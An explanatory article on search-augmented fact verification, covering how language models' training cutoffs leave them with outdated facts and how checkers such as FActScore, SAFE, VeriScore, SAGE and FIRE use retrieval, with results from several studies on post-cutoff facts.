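# Search-augmented fact verification as a remedy for outdated model knowledge

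## Stale knowledge and why fact-checkers look claims up

Search-augmented fact verification uses a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to check statements. A search component looks through a document collection or the live web for relevant text, and the model then judges the statement against that text. People use the method to check news claims, references in scientific papers and the output of other language models, which often contains hallucinations (fluent statements with no basis in fact).

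A main reason for the search is that a language model by itself works from old information. Developers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until it predicts a very large body of text well. Its parametric knowledge, or memory for short, is what it can then state from those weights alone. The training text stops at a date called the training cutoff, and later use of the model does not move that date. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026), a study of how well models judge their own knowledge, gives September 2024 as the reported cutoff of OpenAI's GPT-5, so anyone who questions GPT-5 in December 2026 without a search is relying on information more than two years out of date.

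China was the world's most populous country for a long time. On 24 April 2023, the United Nations projected in *India to overtake China as world's most populous country in April 2023* (2023) that India's population would reach 1,425,775,850 by the end of that month and then pass mainland China's. A model whose training data stop in 2022 can only have learned the answer "China", which is now stale, meaning that it was once correct but no longer is at the time of the question. For this model, the most populous country is a post-cutoff fact, one whose value changed after the training cutoff.

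Written records go stale in the same way. Yin, Sun and colleagues introduced SelfAware in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (May 2023). SelfAware is a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with an answer key) that contains both answerable and unanswerable questions. They drew the answerable ones from three collections dating from 2016 to 2018. Jiang, Chang and colleagues point out in *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) that the key still gives China as the most populous country, so a model that answers "India" loses the point.

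### Why a model does not notice the change

A model's outdated answers read as fluently as its correct ones, and how unsure the model seems is a poor guide to which facts need looking up. In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) assembled 3,511 questions about who holds posts such as head of government or head coach, and about who owns what. They used dated records from Wikidata, a structured database related to Wikipedia, to label each question by whether the answer had changed after a given model's cutoff. They then tested whether existing detectors, which look for signs of error, uncertainty or inconsistency, could tell the changed facts from the unchanged ones. The detectors' AUROC, the probability of ranking a random changed fact above a random unchanged one, was between 0.49 and 0.56, where guessing would score 0.5.

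A simple classifier that Elbadry and colleagues trained on the models' hidden states, the intermediate numbers a model computes on the way to its answer, did much better, at 0.80 to 0.93 across six models. The hidden states therefore do contain some sign that an answer is stale. The classifier more plausibly detects that a post is prone or due to change hands than who now holds it, since in most cases the training text was unlikely to name the new office-holder. Using the classifier requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial model do not have.

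The same study distinguishes outdated answers from invented ones. When asked who coaches Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, Llama-2 named Thomas Tuchel, a former coach. When asked about a Croatian club, it named a man the records never list as its coach. The answer "China" is outdated, like the Tuchel answer. It was once true and a great deal of text repeated it, so a detector built to catch fabrications would find little to flag.

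A model can also give an outdated answer when its training cutoff is later than the change. A model with a 2024 cutoff was trained on decades of text that names China as the most populous country and about a year of text that names India. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) looked for conflicts between older and newer facts in four small open models, using 8,746 records of one office-holder replacing another. Among the records where a model could produce the newer name at all, 4 to 10 percent showed a conflict, meaning that the model favoured the older name when asked the plain question even though the newer one was in its weights. Putting a date in front of the question brought out the newer name in 61 to 81 percent of these conflicts. Hossain and colleagues suspect that models favour the older fact because it is repeated more often in the training text,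 though they tested this only indirectly.

Models don't reliably report where their knowledge ends. *LLMLagBench* (2025), a benchmark for locating cutoffs, compares the date a developer states, the date the model gives when asked, and the date or dates at which tests detect a break in its knowledge. The three often disagree. For Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, the developer states August 2023, the tests point to April and August 2023, and the model answered 2021. By that answer, India's rise came two years after the model's knowledge ended, but its training data actually ran some months past that event. Across 2,226 dated facts, *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* reports that some models overstate what they know and others understate it.

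### What a stale verifier does with a true claim

Here, a checker is the whole system that splits a text into short claims, gathers evidence and returns verdicts. The verifier is the language model in that system that judges each claim, with or without evidence. Its prior is its verdict before it receives any evidence. Without a search, the prior is the final verdict, and the outcome depends on whether the claim and the verifier's knowledge are up to date.

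| Claim | Verifier with current memory (India) | Verifier with outdated memory (China) |
|---|---|---|
| "India is the most populous country" (current, true) | Accepts it, correctly | Rejects it: a true claim flagged as a hallucination |
| "China is the most populous country" (outdated, false) | Rejects it, correctly | Accepts it: a false claim passes |

The stale verifier gets both claims wrong. If a newer model writes "India" and an older model verifies the text, the verifier flags the correct answer as an error. If both models are stale, the first writes "China", the verifier accepts it, and the user receives a false statement marked as verified.

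Language models often flag genuine recent papers as fabricated when they check scientific references from memory. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) gave models a mix of genuine and fabricated bibliography entries and asked them to judge each one from memory. GPT-5.1, an older OpenAI model, wrongly flagged 41.1 percent of the genuine papers from 2021–2023 and 75.9 percent of those from 2024–2025. Eight of the twelve models flagged well over half of the genuine recent papers. Two Anthropic models held steady at 12.0 and 7.3 percent, although Kim and colleagues cannot rule out that these two had seen the same records in training. A new paper differs a little from the population example because the model remembers no older fact that conflicts with it. The models that over-flag therefore seem to treat unfamiliarity itself as a sign of fabrication.

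Kim and colleagues also tried the simplest remedy, a line in the prompt reminding the model that it has a cutoff and should answer "uncertain" when a paper might be too recent. False alarms fell to zero on the recent papers GPT-5.1 still ruled on. But it also abstained, or declined to rule, on 52.7 percent of papers from before its cutoff, which is too many for a useful checker. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better with the same line, abstaining on 48.9 percent of the recent papers and only 8.7 percent of the older ones.

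The table above assumes that a verifier whose memory holds the old fact will accept the old claim, but real models do not always do so. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) tested models on outdated claims that named an athlete's former club, all about transfers too recent for the training data. Without evidence, Google's gemma-4-31b endorsed 25 of 50 such claims and Alibaba's qwen3-8b endorsed one. The smaller model had no knowledge of the transfers, and either rejected the claims or answered that it could not verify them. A verifier that rejects old and new claims alike will be right about the old ones by accident, so Walters and colleagues pair each outdated claim with a current version. On these pairs, excluding abstentions, their models were right 45.7 to 58.4 percent of the time without search, close to chance.

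### Looking the claim up

To check the claim that India is the most populous country, a verifier with retrieval fetches a passage on world population and judges whether it supports the claim. A model with a 2022 cutoff can do this correctly in 2026 because the passage contains the answer. In experiments by Walters and colleagues, search raised accuracy on the paired claims by 27 to 42 percentage points.

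Even after a search, the verdict may not reflect the world. The verifier's memory, the retrieved document, and the state of the world on the day of the question can all differ, and the checker has access only to the first two. For example, the United Nations release of April 2023 announces that India is overtaking China in population, and its opening sentence reads that China "will soon cede its long-held status". That was accurate when published, but it misleads anyone who retrieves the sentence today without its date. The release adds that the day of the crossing is approximate and subject to revision, so for some weeks in 2023 no document could have settled which country had more people.

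A model's memory and the document it finds can also both be wrong. Walters and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model with its own web search, whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal, and told it that the date was 8 August 2026. The model ran one search, received 18 results, opened none of them and confirmed the claim, citing an old article on PayPal's own site. Enrique Lores had replaced Chriss on 1 March. The model's memory was presumably out of date as well, and it is unclear from the record of the exchange whether the verdict came from memory or from the article.

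Three failures of this remedy recur in the research. Source lag is the delay between a change in the world and its appearance in the evidence a checker can retrieve. During that delay, even a faultless search returns the outdated answer, "China". Contradictory sources are retrieved documents that support different answers, some India and some China, so the verifier must choose. Override occurs when the verifier has correct evidence for India but keeps its wrong prior, China.

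Like neglected web pages, large bibliographic databases can be out of date. Kim and colleagues report that these databases take weeks to months to list new preprints, so a search for a real recent paper can return nothing and seem to confirm the verifier's suspicion that the paper doesn't exist.

The opposite of override is over-deference, in which the verifier drops a correct prior because the retrieved evidence is wrong. Jiang and colleagues observed something close to it with BoolQ, a 2019 set of yes/no questions that come with a supporting passage. They subtracted the share of a model's answers that matched the old answer key from the share that matched present facts. For Qwen2.5-7B, the difference was +2.67 points without the passages and −12.22 points with them, so the old passages shifted its answers toward the outdated key.

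Search-augmented verification is harder to tune than it looks because both retrieved text and the model's memory can be wrong. A verifier that always follows the retrieved text will never override good evidence, but it will repeat its sources' errors and miss changes they have not yet reported. Relying more on memory protects it against bad pages but makes it more likely to use facts that changed after its training cutoff. The right balance depends on how often the sources are right, which varies with the subject and with how recently the fact changed.

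### What different studies can reveal

Different failures can produce the same wrong verdict, so researchers need studies that separate the causes. Some compare verdicts on post-cutoff facts with and without search to measure how much staleness the search removes. This comparison alone can't show whether a remaining error came from an old page or from the verifier's memory. Studies of outdated sources examine the age of the evidence, so they can reveal source lag. Researchers also plant contradictory documents to learn which ones a verifier follows, but this doesn't show how often a real search returns conflicting documents.

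Detecting override requires a record of what the model believed before it saw evidence. In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) first questioned a verifier repeatedly without evidence, then supplied gold evidence, the passage that settles the claim. For recent events, they kept 3,995 true claims that all seven of their models got wrong from memory. The error rate before evidence is therefore 100 percent by construction and doesn't measure how common stale knowledge is. The selection does make it easy to see how models respond to evidence. Even with the right passage, Microsoft's Phi-4 still got about three quarters of the claims wrong. Source lag cannot arise in this design because the experimenters supply the passage.

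The test can also be run in reverse, by removing the supporting evidence and checking whether the verdict changes. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) describes this version, in which the verdict often stays the same. Ordinary accuracy scores don't reveal this problem. A verifier that accepts "India" with or without the population table is right today, but its verdict rests at least partly on memory and may not follow the table when the ranking next changes.

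When a fact-checking system's logs are available, researchers can trace an error to the search, the choice of passage or the final judgment. Auditors of public chatbots usually don't have logs. They see the question, the answer and perhaps some links, so they can estimate how often users receive outdated answers but can seldom establish why.

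## How search-based checkers work and what they assume about time

Most search-based checkers follow the same steps. A language model splits a text into atomic claims, short statements that each carry one piece of information. It then rewrites each claim so that it makes sense on its own, replacing "he" or "the company" with a name. The checker turns the claim into a search query, retrieves passages and passes them to a verifier, which gives a verdict on the claim. Finally, the checker adds up the verdicts into a score for the whole text.

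A checker might split the sentence "India, which passed China in 2023, is the most populous country and has its capital in New Delhi" into three claims. The first, that India passed China in 2023, describes a dated event and will stay true. The second, that India is the most populous country, is true now but may stop being true. The third, that the capital is New Delhi, has been true for decades. The checkers below put all three claims through the same steps, and none of them flags that the second could go out of date.

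The splitting step can also drop a date given in the text. A model might reduce "In 2022, China was the most populous country" to "China was the most populous country", which is harder to judge.

### FActScore and the fixed source

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FACTSCORE*, set the pattern that later checkers follow. They wanted to score long answers, in which true and false statements often share a sentence. For an answer y, the score is

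f(y) = (1 / |A|) × Σ 1[a is supported by C], summed over every a in A

where A is the list of atomic facts in the answer and C is a chosen knowledge source, in their case English Wikipedia. The bracket counts 1 if C supports the fact and 0 if it doesn't, so an answer with 30 facts, 21 of them supported, scores 70 percent. A model's FActScore is the average over all the prompts it answers, leaving out those it declines.

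The definition assumes that whether C supports a fact is beyond debate, that every fact matters equally, and that the pieces of information in C do not conflict or overlap. Min and colleagues chose biographies because biographies come reasonably close to meeting these conditions. They asked three systems to write about 183 people and paid human annotators to check each fact. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, scored 42.5 percent, ChatGPT scored 58.3 percent, and PerplexityAI, which searches the web before it answers, scored 71.5 percent.

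PerplexityAI can look up Wikipedia but still falls short of 100, partly because facts that are irrelevant to the request lower the score even if they are true. By the published label counts, about 12 percent of the facts in its answers lacked support and about 16 percent were irrelevant, often because the system had copied search results that did not address the request.

Human checking cost $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version. InstructGPT splits the text into facts, a retriever picks five passages from the person's Wikipedia page, and a verifier reads the passages and the fact, followed by "True or False?". They report an error rate under 2 percent, meaning that the automatic score came within two points of the human one, but only for the best variant on each system's biographies. Other variants with retrieval differed from the human score by up to 17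 points, and a user without human labels can't know which variant will be best.

The error rate also compares totals, so a wrongly accepted fact and a wrongly rejected one cancel out. Min and colleagues sorted 30 wrong verdicts that ChatGPT gave as a verifier. They found that 70 percent came from passages with no direct evidence and 17 percent from passages that distracted the model. Only 3 percent were simple misjudgements of the right passage.

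Retrieval still helped a great deal. When ChatGPT judged its own biographies from memory, it scored them at 90.1 percent, while humans scored them at 58.3 percent. With retrieved passages, ChatGPT's score fell to 65.1 percent. *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025), which tested open models as verifiers, found that the choice of verifier matters too. On InstructGPT biographies that humans had scored at 42.5 percent, Google's Gemma gave 48.8 percent and Olmo gave 67.1 percent.

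The automatic version checks claims against a copy of Wikipedia from 1 April 2023, a few weeks before India was due to pass China in population. If someone used the same copy today, "India is the most populous country" would presumably be labelled "not supported" and "China is the most populous country" "supported". Both verdicts would be correct under the definition, which depends only on whether C supports a claim and has no term for the date.

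Min and colleagues acknowledge this. They define the score relative to a source that its users trust, and they told annotators to mark a fact "not supported" whenever Wikipedia lacked it, regardless of what the annotators knew. To see how often this rule rejected true facts, they searched the wider web for 30 unsupported facts about little-known people and found that three were true but missing from Wikipedia. A changed fact is a harder case than a missing one because an outdated copy of the source supports the wrong answer.

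A frozen source has the advantage that two laboratories scoring the same text a year apart check it against the same evidence, whereas a live search can return different pages each day. This consistency probably matters more than freshness when ranking models on biographies of established figures. It doesn't matter more when checking news, and Min and colleagues suggest using a collection of news articles as the source for recent events.

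The third assumption, that C contains no conflicts, also means that the verifier never has to choose between an old page and a new one. Even Wikipedia has some conflicts. Its page on the Australian politician Tim Fischer gave both 2008 and 2009 as the start of his posting as ambassador to the Holy See. Min and colleagues say the score does not apply to sources whose texts frequently conflict. A collection with population tables from both 2022 and 2024 would break the assumption, so a good FActScore result is not evidence that a checker can handle such a collection.

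### Moving to the live web

SAFE, which Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, replaces the frozen copy with Google Search. According to *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024), SAFE reuses FActScore's instructions for splitting a text, then adds two steps. FActScore reads only the page of the person in question, so it can check "he won the prize" as written. A web search needs the person's name, so SAFE uses a model to rewrite each vague claim. It then uses a model again to decide whether each claim is relevant enough to check. When Song and colleagues ran these steps on five texts, the relevance check discarded 11 percent of 211 claims, and more than half of the discarded claims were relevant.

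A live search can return evidence as recent as the newest web pages, so SAFE could find today's population ranking. It can also return old pages that conflict with newer ones, a problem FActScore assumed would not occur.

VeriScore, Song and colleagues' own checker, extracts claims more selectively. It keeps only verifiable claims, each describing a single event or state with the details of time and place needed to identify it, and leaves out opinions, advice and fiction. To resolve references, the model reads up to three sentences before the one in focus and one after it. Three annotators compared its claims with SAFE's on 120 texts and preferred VeriScore's in 93 percent of their judgements. The instruction to keep details of time protects dates already in the text, but VeriScore has no step for adding a date to an undated claim.

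VeriScore then sends the claim to Google as the query and collects up to ten results. This could make an outdated claim harder to catch, because a search for "China is the most populous country" uses the same words as older pages and may well bring them up. The verifier receives each result's title, snippet (the few lines a search engine displays) and link, so it can determine a page's age only if one of those includes a date.

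VeriScore counts a claim as supported only if every part of it has a supporting result and no result contradicts any part. A claim is contradicted if some part has contradicting results and no supporting ones, and inconclusive if some part has no evidence either way or has evidence on both sides. For scoring, Song and colleagues merge "contradicted" and "inconclusive" into "unsupported".

Suppose nine snippets name India as the most populous country and one old snippet names China. Under the rule, the claims about India and China are both inconclusive and therefore unsupported. The rule rejects the current claim along with the outdated one, and the user can't tell from the verdicts which is which. A language model may apply the rule less strictly than its definition requires.

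Such conflicts were rare when human annotators applied these definitions to 320 claims from model answers. They found 55 percent supported, 2.8 percent contradicted, 40 percent lacking evidence and 2.2 percent with evidence on both sides. Few of those claims are likely to have concerned recently changed facts, so the 2.2 percent figure is a poor guide to how often old and new pages conflict after a change.

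Song and colleagues checked 15 inconclusive claims by hand, reading whole pages instead of snippets, and settled only one. Many of the claims were too vague or too intricate for any single page to confirm. Full pages might help more with simple claims about who holds an office, because the date is usually easier to find there.

VeriScore combines its verdicts on individual claims into one score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of an answer's claims that the evidence supports. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by K, capped at 1, where K is the median number of claims that models produce for that kind of prompt. Because the score includes recall, a model can't do well by writing one safe sentence. A single stale fact has little effect on either quantity. If the checker correctly rejects one of an answer's 23 claims as outdated and supports the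 rest, precision is still 96 percent, even if the user asked the question to get that one fact.

### The cost of checking every claim

VeriScore is slow. Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025), in *VERIFASTSCORE*, calculate that an average answer of 14 sentences yields 23 claims. The checker therefore makes 14 calls to extract the claims, 23 searches and 23 calls to verify them. These 60 steps take about 100 seconds.

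VeriFastScore extracts and judges claims in a single model call. It first searches with the answer's original sentences and pools the snippets, then uses one small model to list the claims with their verdicts. It is 6.6 times faster overall than VeriScore, and its scores correlate with VeriScore's at 0.80, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

Rajendhran and colleagues trained the model on VeriScore's verdicts, so the correlation measures how well it imitates VeriScore rather than how often it is right. If VeriScore mishandles old snippets, a model that imitates it well will probably do the same. Pooling also places each claim among about 186 snippets, most retrieved for other sentences, which gives outdated passages more chances to interfere with the verdict.

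*SAGE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2025) uses more resources to search more thoroughly. It judges short answers to questions, so it doesn't need to split them up first. In each of three rounds, a model writes a query, summarizes the top three snippets, and notes whether the summary supports the answer and what is still missing. Those notes guide the next query. After the third round, the model reads the full record and gives a verdict.

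SAGE writes its first query from the question, without using the answer it is checking, so the query doesn't repeat the wording of an outdated claim. In one example, a model's answer gave Félix Hernández's 2012 perfect game as baseball's most recent. SAGE searched for the last perfect game in the major leagues, found that Domingo Germán had thrown one in June 2023, and then searched for perfect games after 2012. It rejected the answer as outdated.

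Badshah and colleagues used Cohen's kappa to measure how closely the verdicts matched those of human judges, with 0 meaning agreement no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. On a set of ambiguous questions, the judging model scored 0.38 from memory, 0.65 with one plain search and 0.91 with all three rounds, so the first search accounted for about half of the gain. With Tavily in place of Google results, the three-round score fell to 0.70.

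They also used FreshQA, a question set designed to include answers that change. They compared verdicts with those of a GPT-4 judge that could see the reference answers. When GPT-3.5 checked its own answers, its verdicts matched the judge's 51 percent of the time from memory and 79 percent with SAGE. The reference answers came from a December 2024 release, while Badshah and colleagues describe running experiments in 2025. If an answer changed in between, a correct verdict from a live search would count as a mistake.

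One example in the SAGE paper has since gone out of date. In 2025, SAGE was asked where the EMNLP conference was taking place "this year" and correctly found Suzhou, China. A footnote in the paper adds that the 2026 conference is in Hungary. A verdict on an undated claim therefore needs a date, and a stored "true" or "false" does not include one.

The judging model can still rely on its memory after further rounds of search. SAGE's instructions allow it to use its own knowledge when the evidence is inconclusive, and to accept an answer on that basis if it is confident. Of 100 cases where SAGE disagreed with humans, Badshah and colleagues attribute 13 percent to the model falling back on memory and 7 percent to conflicting evidence. They also acknowledge that SAGE cannot discount several sources that agree on an outdated claim. Three rounds of search can uncover a current page that is hard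 to find, but if most of the pages returned are old, the additional evidence may only strengthen the wrong conclusion.

A full SAGE check takes ten model calls, three searches and about 26 seconds, compared with under two seconds for a judgement from memory. The list price is under half a cent per answer, so the delay is probably a bigger obstacle than the cost.

### FIRE and the search that may never happen

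Xie, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *FIRE*, cut costs by letting the verifier decide whether to search at all. They argue that a model already knows many of the facts it checks, and that looking those up is wasteful. FIRE's central rule is

f(c, E, k) = a final answer if the model is confident, or a new search query if it is not

where c is the claim, E the evidence gathered so far and k the model's own knowledge. At the start E is empty. Each search adds its results to E, and the model decides again, up to a fixed limit.

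With GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, FIRE spent on average 7.6 times less on model calls and 16.5 times less on searches than three earlier checkers, with similar accuracy. At the price Xie and colleagues give, about a tenth of a cent per search, FIRE's search bill works out to roughly 190 searches for 559 claims, or one for every three claims, compared with about five per claim for SAFE.

Under this rule, a verifier that is confident in an outdated answer will not search for a current one. Suppose its memory ends in 2022 and it receives the claim that India is the most populous country. E is empty, so the first decision depends on memory alone. If the model is confident that the answer is China, it rejects the claim and stops, and FIRE has no later step at which a current page could correct it. How often outdated verifiers are this confident still has to be measured.

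Xie and colleagues found that skipping the search is common. GPT-4o-mini settled most claims in BingCheck, one of their four test sets, without searching. It did so with no evidence supplied, although it had been told to judge from the supplied evidence and to search if that was insufficient. When told to give its verdict without writing out its reasoning, the model searched at least once for most claims. Its knowledge was the same in both conditions, so its readiness to search must depend partly on how it is asked to respond.

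Xie and colleagues also tried a version of the checker that has to search at least once. On 631 claims, this raised the cost of searching from $0.44 to $0.83. The checker caught 78 percent of false claims, up from 74 percent, but accepted 81 percent of true claims, down from 84 percent. The researchers saw no overall benefit and kept search optional.

This was a reasonable choice for their data. However, none of the four test sets was built around facts that had changed, and GPT-4o did about as well on BingCheck without search. A test made mostly of stable, familiar claims can show what skipping a search saves, but it can show little about the errors this causes when the answer has changed. Xie and colleagues examined 135 errors by hand and attribute 16 to wrong knowledge stored in the model, but they don't report how many of those 16 involved facts that had once been correct.

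Nobody appears to have tested FIRE on facts that changed after the verifier's cutoff, so the size of the problem is unknown, but two related studies suggest that it is real. In one, Elbadry and colleagues found that uncertainty detectors could barely tell changed facts from unchanged ones. They also simulated a system that ranked questions by a warning signal, supplied the correct dated answer for those at the top and kept the model's own answer for the rest. Uncertainty was usable as the signal, but the system had to look up 29 percent of questions to reach the accuracy that a classifier reading the model's hidden states reached with 20 percent. These figures don't transfer directly to FIRE, which relies on a different signal, the confidence a model acts on when it chooses between answering and searching.

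*Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) tests more directly whether commercial models use their search tools when they should. It uses questions about textbook knowledge and about news from 17–18 November 2025, after the models' cutoffs. It cautions that some of the models' apparent self-knowledge is sensitivity to a question's wording. News questions also make the decision to search easier, because the model has learned no older answer that could make a search seem unnecessary.

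A designer can avoid the problem by making the first search compulsory. The checker in *Stop or Clarify?* (2026) always retrieves passages first, using the claim as the query, and only then decides whether it needs more. It draws them from a collection indexed in advance, so its evidence can still be old. FIRE's forced-search version would also make the search compulsory, but on the live web, for about six cents more per hundred claims. The extra cost seems worthwhile for claims about office-holders, prices or records.

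### Four steps that must all succeed

A checker can use evidence to reach the right verdict on a changed fact only if four things happen in order. The table traces them for the claim that India is the most populous country, using a verifier whose outdated knowledge is that China is. The 95 percent rates are illustrative, not measured.

| Step | What has to happen | How it fails | Illustrative success rate |
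|---|---|---|---|
| Search | The checker looks the claim up | The verifier is confident in "China" and answers from memory | 95% |
| Retrieve | The results include a page that names India | Source lag, or a query that brings up only old pages | 95% |
| Select | The verifier relies on that page over its rivals | An older page that names China prevails | 95% |
| Accept | The verdict follows the page | Override: the verifier keeps its prior | 95% |

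Each rate applies only to the claims that passed the previous step, so the overall rate is the product of the four, 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81. Nearly one changed fact in five therefore doesn't get a properly grounded verdict, even though each step succeeds 95% of the time. Some of those claims may still get the right verdict by accident.

A single weak step limits the overall result. If a confident verifier under FIRE's rule searched for only half of the changed facts, the product of the four rates would fall to about 43 percent, and perfecting the other three steps would raise it to at most 50 percent. SAGE's repeated searches mainly improve the second step, and do little for the third if old pages outnumber new ones. The real rates surely differ between steps and between subjects, which is why work such as *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) examines retrieval, the decision to search and the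 final judgement separately.

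## Experiments on facts that changed after training

Walters and colleagues ran the most detailed recent comparison of the same models with and without search. They found that search cut the error rate on post-cutoff facts by 57 to 94 percent, depending on the model and the search tool.

Suitable facts are awkward to collect because training cutoffs differ, so a change that postdates one model's cutoff may predate another's. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a set of factuality tests, leaves post-cutoff facts out of its search test for this reason and relies on obscure subjects and multi-step questions instead. Walters and colleagues used only changes that came after the latest cutoff reported for any of their models.

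### Early measurements

Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023) introduced FreshQA in *FreshLLMs*. It contains 600 questions in four groups: those whose answers never change, those whose answers change over several years, those whose answers change within a year or less, and those with a false premise. In April 2023 they tested GPT-4, whose training data ended in 2021, with and without Google results. Their method sends the question to Google unchanged and puts about ten results into the prompt, oldest first, each with its source, date, title and snippet. A few worked examples show the model how to pick the most current answer.

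Under strict marking, which counts an answer as wrong if it contains any false or outdated statement, search raised GPT-4's accuracy from 12.0 to 59.2 percent on fast-changing facts and from 4.0 to 77.6 percent on slow-changing ones. Part of this gain came from questions that GPT-4 had declined to answer, since it refused 60 percent of the fast-changing ones without search. In fact-checking, that part of the gain would mean giving a verdict where the model had given none, rather than correcting an outdated one. Search also raised accuracy on facts that never change, from 64.3 to 94.4 percent, so it was filling gaps unrelated to outdated knowledge as well.

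The number of search results mattered more than their order. GPT-4 scored 61.4 percent on the whole set with one result and 77.6 percent with fifteen. When Vu and colleagues supplied only snippets, it scored 74.8 percent with the snippets sorted by date and 72.4 percent with them shuffled.

FreshQA has since become easier to answer from memory. In *LiveNewsBench*, Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2026) tested models without internet access on a recent version, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 74.3 percent of all questions and 46.8 percent of the fast-changing ones. A comparison on FreshQA today would therefore understate how much search helps with facts the model has never seen. Their own questions come from news of November and December 2025, and search raised accuracy on them by 17 to 74.5 points. But they chose events with settled answers, so search did not have to replace an outdated answer.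 Some of the variation in these gains also reflects errors in using the tools. Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open model, got the format of its search commands wrong in 44 percent of cases.

Tian, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Web Retrieval Agents for Evidence-Based Misinformation Detection*, compared verdicts made with and without web search on claims from PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site. All the claims date from October 2021 or later, after GPT-3.5's cutoff in March 2021. In the search setup, one model reasons about the claim and writes search requests, and a second model with web access summarizes what it finds. They scored verdicts by macro F1, which gives true and false claims equal weight even though false ones were more common. With search, GPT-3.5's score rose from 59.3 to 64.7 percent.

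A later version of GPT-4 gained more from search, rising from 58.9 to 71.7 percent. Outdated knowledge can't explain that gain, because the model's December 2023 cutoff fell after every claim in the set. Tian and colleagues suspect that models memorise facts incompletely and that stronger models reason better about what they find. The search could also find PolitiFact's own ruling. When the researchers blocked that site in a version using DuckDuckGo, GPT-4's score fell from 70.3 to 66.9 percent, still well above its score without search. On FEVER-v2, a set of claims built from Wikipedia, search didn't improve GPT-4's score and lowered GPT-3.5's by about five points.

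A gain from search measures the correction of outdated knowledge only if the facts are known to have changed after training. Many test sets mix changed facts with obscure or difficult ones. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports gains of 2.1 to 30.6 points for 13 models, and this mixing is a reason for caution in interpreting them.

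### The design of *Retrieved but Not Read*

Walters and colleagues collected 225 facts that changed after 16 February 2026. The largest group is 62 new clauses in American drug labels, followed by 52 financial facts such as quarterly revenues, 47 transfers of athletes between clubs and 43 deaths. Another 13 concern senior officers of large companies, and eight concern chemicals that authorities reclassified by cancer risk. Every fact has an old and a new value, so the researchers can tell a stale answer from one that is otherwise wrong. They also measure each model's ordinary error rate on about 120 facts that did not change.

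OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna was first tested with its own live web search. Luna and five open models were then tested with saved search results. One open model ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning, which made seven configurations in total. For each of 223 facts, the researchers ran one search, saved ten results and gave them to every configuration. A model could open the listed pages and look for text within them, but any new query returned the same list.

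The frozen lists make the models comparable, since none of them can benefit from a better search engine. A badly worded query also can't hurt a model's results, and every list contains the correct page, because the researchers added it to the 62 lists where the search had not found it. Source lag can't arise under these conditions, so the frozen results are an upper estimate of how these models would do with the same search engine on the open web.

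### How much search removed

The table shows the effect of search on claims that gave either the old value or the new one. The accuracy figures exclude abstentions, and the reduction in the error rate is calculated from the published counts.

| Configuration | Claims right, no search | Claims right, search | Cut in error rate | Open questions right, search | Searches that opened no page |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
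| Luna, live search | 55.7% | 97.5% | 94% | 93.5% | 53.6% |
| Luna, frozen list | 54.6% | 89.6% | 77% | 91.8% | 9.9% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 53.6% | 93.8% | 87% | 94.4% | 13.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 51.0% | 93.1% | 86% | 92.4% | 2.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 52.1% | 92.4% | 84% | 95.4% | 7.9% |
| gemma-4-31b | 45.7% | 77.2% | 58% | 92.0% | 64.6% |
| gemma-4-31b, reasoning | 47.6% | 77.5% | 57% | 89.6% | 56.5% |
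| qwen3-8b | 58.4% | 85.4% | 65% | 85.8% | 76.0% |

Search raised the models' accuracy on claims by 27 to 42 points. It also let them judge claims they had declined to judge without it, a benefit the accuracy figures don't show because they exclude abstentions. GLM-5.3-Flash judged 194 claims without search, 104 of them correctly, and 385 with search, 361 of them correctly.

Abstentions also affect the results on open questions, such as "Which club does Bernardo Silva play for?" Accuracy with search on these questions ranged from 85.8 to 95.4 percent. The most accurate model, gpt-oss-20b, gave 165 correct answers. GLM-5.3-Flash scored a point lower but gave 201 correct answers because it answered more questions.

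Gemma scored 92.0 percent on open questions but only 77.2 percent on claims. A checker built on Gemma might do better if it answered the question first and then compared that answer with the claim, though the study did not test this. The procedure may explain part of the gap. In the frozen runs, the outdated claim had no search of its own and reused the pages opened for its current version. In live search, each claim had its own search, which might also help explain why Luna did better there.

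The prompts probably made the models look more careful than they are in ordinary use. Most prompts asked for a verdict on a fixed final line and allowed "cannot verify" as an answer. In a separate check without search, adding this line lowered Luna's endorsement of false claims by 17.5 points compared with free prose. Luna is also the lightest of the three GPT-5.6 models, so its results may not apply to the other two.

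### Answering from the snippet

When Luna confirmed in August 2026 that Alex Chriss ran PayPal, its single query included Chriss's name and restricted the search to PayPal's main website. Such a query favours old pages. PayPal (2026) had announced the appointment of Enrique Lores on 3 February in its newsroom, which is on a separate domain, so the restricted search may have been unable to reach the announcement. The date is also a problem for the study because it falls 13 days before the cutoff, so Luna's training data could have included the news. The change passed the study's filter, which removed changes announced before 1 February.

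Luna ran at least one live search for every changed fact, but in 53.6 percent of cases it answered without opening a page. With the frozen list, that share ranged from 2.6 percent for gpt-oss-120b to 76.0 percent for qwen3-8b. Zhang and colleagues saw the same pattern on recent news, where every model searched more often than it opened pages.

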